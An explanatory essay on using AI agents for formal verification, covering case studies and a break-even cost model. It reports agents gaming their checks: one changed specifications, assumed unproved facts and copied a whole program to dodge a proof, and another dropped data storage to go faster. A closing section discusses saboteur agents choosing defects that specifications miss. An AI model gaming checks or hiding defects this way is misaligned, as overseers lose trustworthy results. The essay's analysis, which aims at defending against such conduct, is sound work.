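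As far as Dalal could tell, Claude took no shortcuts. It didn't slip in extra assumptions, and when a faulty definition made a theorem easier, it still proved the harder version that the paper claimed. But Claude made mistakes in the definitions and theorem statements, which Dalal calls the trusted base, and Lean couldn't detect them.

Some of these mistakes put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order, which is like confusing "every lock has a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would. This makes a security theorem easier to prove, but the theorem then doesn't cover better-informed attackers. People spent most of their time correcting the definitions and making them readable, which took dozens of rounds of review.

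VEIL is useful evidence because the agent seems to have behaved well throughout, yet what it had proved still needed to be audited. The proofs cover the theorems in the paper but not the software that implements VEIL, which could still contain bugs.

### A program written from specifications alone

Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tried a more ambitious approach for the consultancy Tweag, writing the specifications for a small SAT solver and leaving nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. A SAT solver looks for values for the variables that make a logical formula true. For "(a or b) and not a", a must be false and b true.

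This was much faster than writing the program and proof by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. Spiwack guesses that the proofs used about a hundred times as many tokens as the code. They usually exhausted a weekly allowance in less than two days.

Although it is easy to say what a SAT solver should do, the specification also took work. The proof depended on an invariant about 50 lines long, and Spiwack left out parts of it at first. The part of the program that reads the input had no useful specification. Spiwack still had to read the code carefully, because the specification didn't require a particular algorithm and the agent would make the algorithm worse if that made something easier to prove.

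Unlike the agent in the VEIL trial, this one took many shortcuts. It changed specifications and assumed facts that it should have proved. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. The two trials are hard to compare because Spiwack doesn't name the model, but instructions may explain some of the difference, since Succinct had told Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without permission.

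Spiwack doubts that this is an efficient way to program, but found agents very helpful with existing proofs. When the code changed, the agent repaired the affected proofs, and when it concluded that something couldn't be proved, it produced counterexamples that helped explain why. The effort needed to verify the first version of a program may therefore be a poor predictor of the effort needed for later ones.

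### Sixteen fixes from a few prompts

The cheapest of these trials needed hardly any human work. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs and race conditions. (A race condition is a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.)

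Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues caution in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (2026) that TLA+ checks a model of the software, not the software itself, and that its main checker explores only finite cases. The model can easily be wrong. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI-written model of the program ZooKeeper kept old votes that the real code overwrites. The example comes from a set of tests in which specifications written by leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

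A wrong model of the code does limited harm when the aim is to find bugs, because a developer can check each reported bug against the real code. The error matters more when the check finds nothing, since the real code may contain a bug that isn't in the model. The 16 fixes are a good result for a few prompts, but the published accounts don't include the number of tokens used or how many of the bugs an ordinary AI review would have found.

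The post prompted claims that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, calls this nonsense, despite having taught and promoted TLA+ for years. A tool can only check properties that somebody has thought of, and TLA+ can't express every property.

### Specifications as a guide for AI review

If AI review finds the same bugs for less money, there is little reason to pay for a proof. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, compares AI review with proof on the same bugs in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*. The company's most important theorem is that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fee. Breaking this rule could halt the network. Proving it by hand for a model of the system took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company thinks it would now take less than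 one with agents.

A bug later appeared in the C++ code, which the proof didn't cover. Monad runs transactions in parallel and checks afterwards whether they interfered. One function read an account's balance without properly recording that its result depended on that balance, so the check could miss a change made by another transaction. The bug crashed one computer on a test network.

Category Labs repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document, and it never found the bug. The company then gave it a formal specification of the function. Claude first wrongly argued that the code was correct, but when asked to look for a counterexample, it found the bug without having to write a proof.

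Review without a proof did better in other cases. Opus 4.6 missed a design flaw when it reviewed a document and found it only while attempting a proof, but Opus 4.8 found the same flaw by review alone. Category Labs warns that its sample is too small for firm conclusions and that Opus 4.8 may have seen the earlier work in training.

The company now writes a specification, asks for counterexamples, fixes the problems they reveal, and only then attempts a proof. This order saves money because agents often need days for a proof and sometimes spend that time trying to prove something false. It also makes the specification a better investment, because a team can benefit from it without ever paying for a proof.

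### A break-even calculation

The following figures are invented, but they show how the costs and benefits fit together. Suppose a change to a program has a 5% chance of containing a defect that the ordinary tests miss. Such a defect would cost $20,000, and a further check would catch 80% of them. The most that the check is worth is:

```
0.05 × $20,000 × 0.80 = $800 per change
```

Changing one number at a time gives very different answers:

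| Situation | Chance of a hidden defect | Loss | Share caught | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | $20,000 | 80% | $800 |
| Very simple change | 1% | $20,000 | 80% | $160 |
| Small internal tool | 5% | $500 | 80% | $20 |
| Payment system | 5% | $1,000,000 | 80% | $40,000 |
| Incomplete specification | 5% | $20,000 | 30% | $300 |
| AI review has already caught 60% of defects | 2% | $20,000 | 80% | $320 |

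The loss matters most because it varies most between programs. The last row assumes that the check catches the same share of the defects that remain after review. If the check mostly catches defects that the review has already caught, it is worth less than $320.

A 5% chance of a hidden defect may be an underestimate for some work. The SWE-bench audits suggest that up to three in ten patches that pass their tests are wrong in some way, and agents that game tests produce defects that tests miss. But few of those defects would cost close to $20,000.

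For a proof, the "share caught" is mainly a measure of how much the specification covers.

If a day of expert work costs $1,000, proving a seven-line fix at seL4's rate would cost $3,500, more than four times the break-even cost in the starting case. The proof would be worth its cost only if a defect cost more than about $87,500, which is consistent with the past use of formal verification in aircraft and cryptography.

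When an agent can write proofs cheaply, the cost of the specification matters more. Suppose a specification costs $6,000 to write, each proof costs $50, and checking a change brings a net benefit of $750 after the cost of the proof. The specification pays for itself after eight changes. But if every change also requires $1,000 of work on the specification, each check loses $250 and the specification never pays for itself. This is more likely for a payroll system than for a compression library, because payroll rules change often.

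The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If users bear 90% of the loss, the check is still worth $800 to users and the developer combined, but only $80 to the developer, who pays for it.

### When the agent looks for the omission

All of these figures assume that defects occur by accident. A specification that covers 80% of accidental defects might catch no sabotage, because a hostile agent that can read the specification will choose a defect from the other 20%. De Moura warns that an adversary can study a test suite and plant bugs that evade it, and the same applies to specifications.

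The value of a specification depends on the average harm it prevents when the agent is careless, but on the worst harm it still allows when the agent is hostile. Suppose a hostile agent could either leak customers' data, which would cost $1 million, or slow the service down, which would cost $50,000. A specification that rules out only the leak saves $950,000, because the agent can then only slow the service down. One that rules out only the slowdown saves nothing, because the agent would have chosen the leak anyway. A careless agent might cause either harm by accident, so both specifications would prevent some losses.

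Agents with benign goals can also seek out omissions in a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a measure of safety that works well in normal conditions may fail once a capable system optimises for it. The agent that stopped storing data was only trying to make a database faster. But such an agent looks for omissions that improve its score or save it work, so a team can guess where to look by asking which program would meet the specification and run fastest or take the least work to write. With a hostile agent, any omission might matter, including one that makes the program slower and the proof harder.

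Who writes the specification also matters more if the agent might be a saboteur. The VEIL definitions modeled attackers who knew too little. This seems to have been an honest mistake, but a saboteur could have written the same definitions on purpose, and a reviewer couldn't have told the difference. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand because correcting Claude's took so long. A team that suspected its agent of sabotage would have to write them by hand even if that took longer than correcting the agent's.
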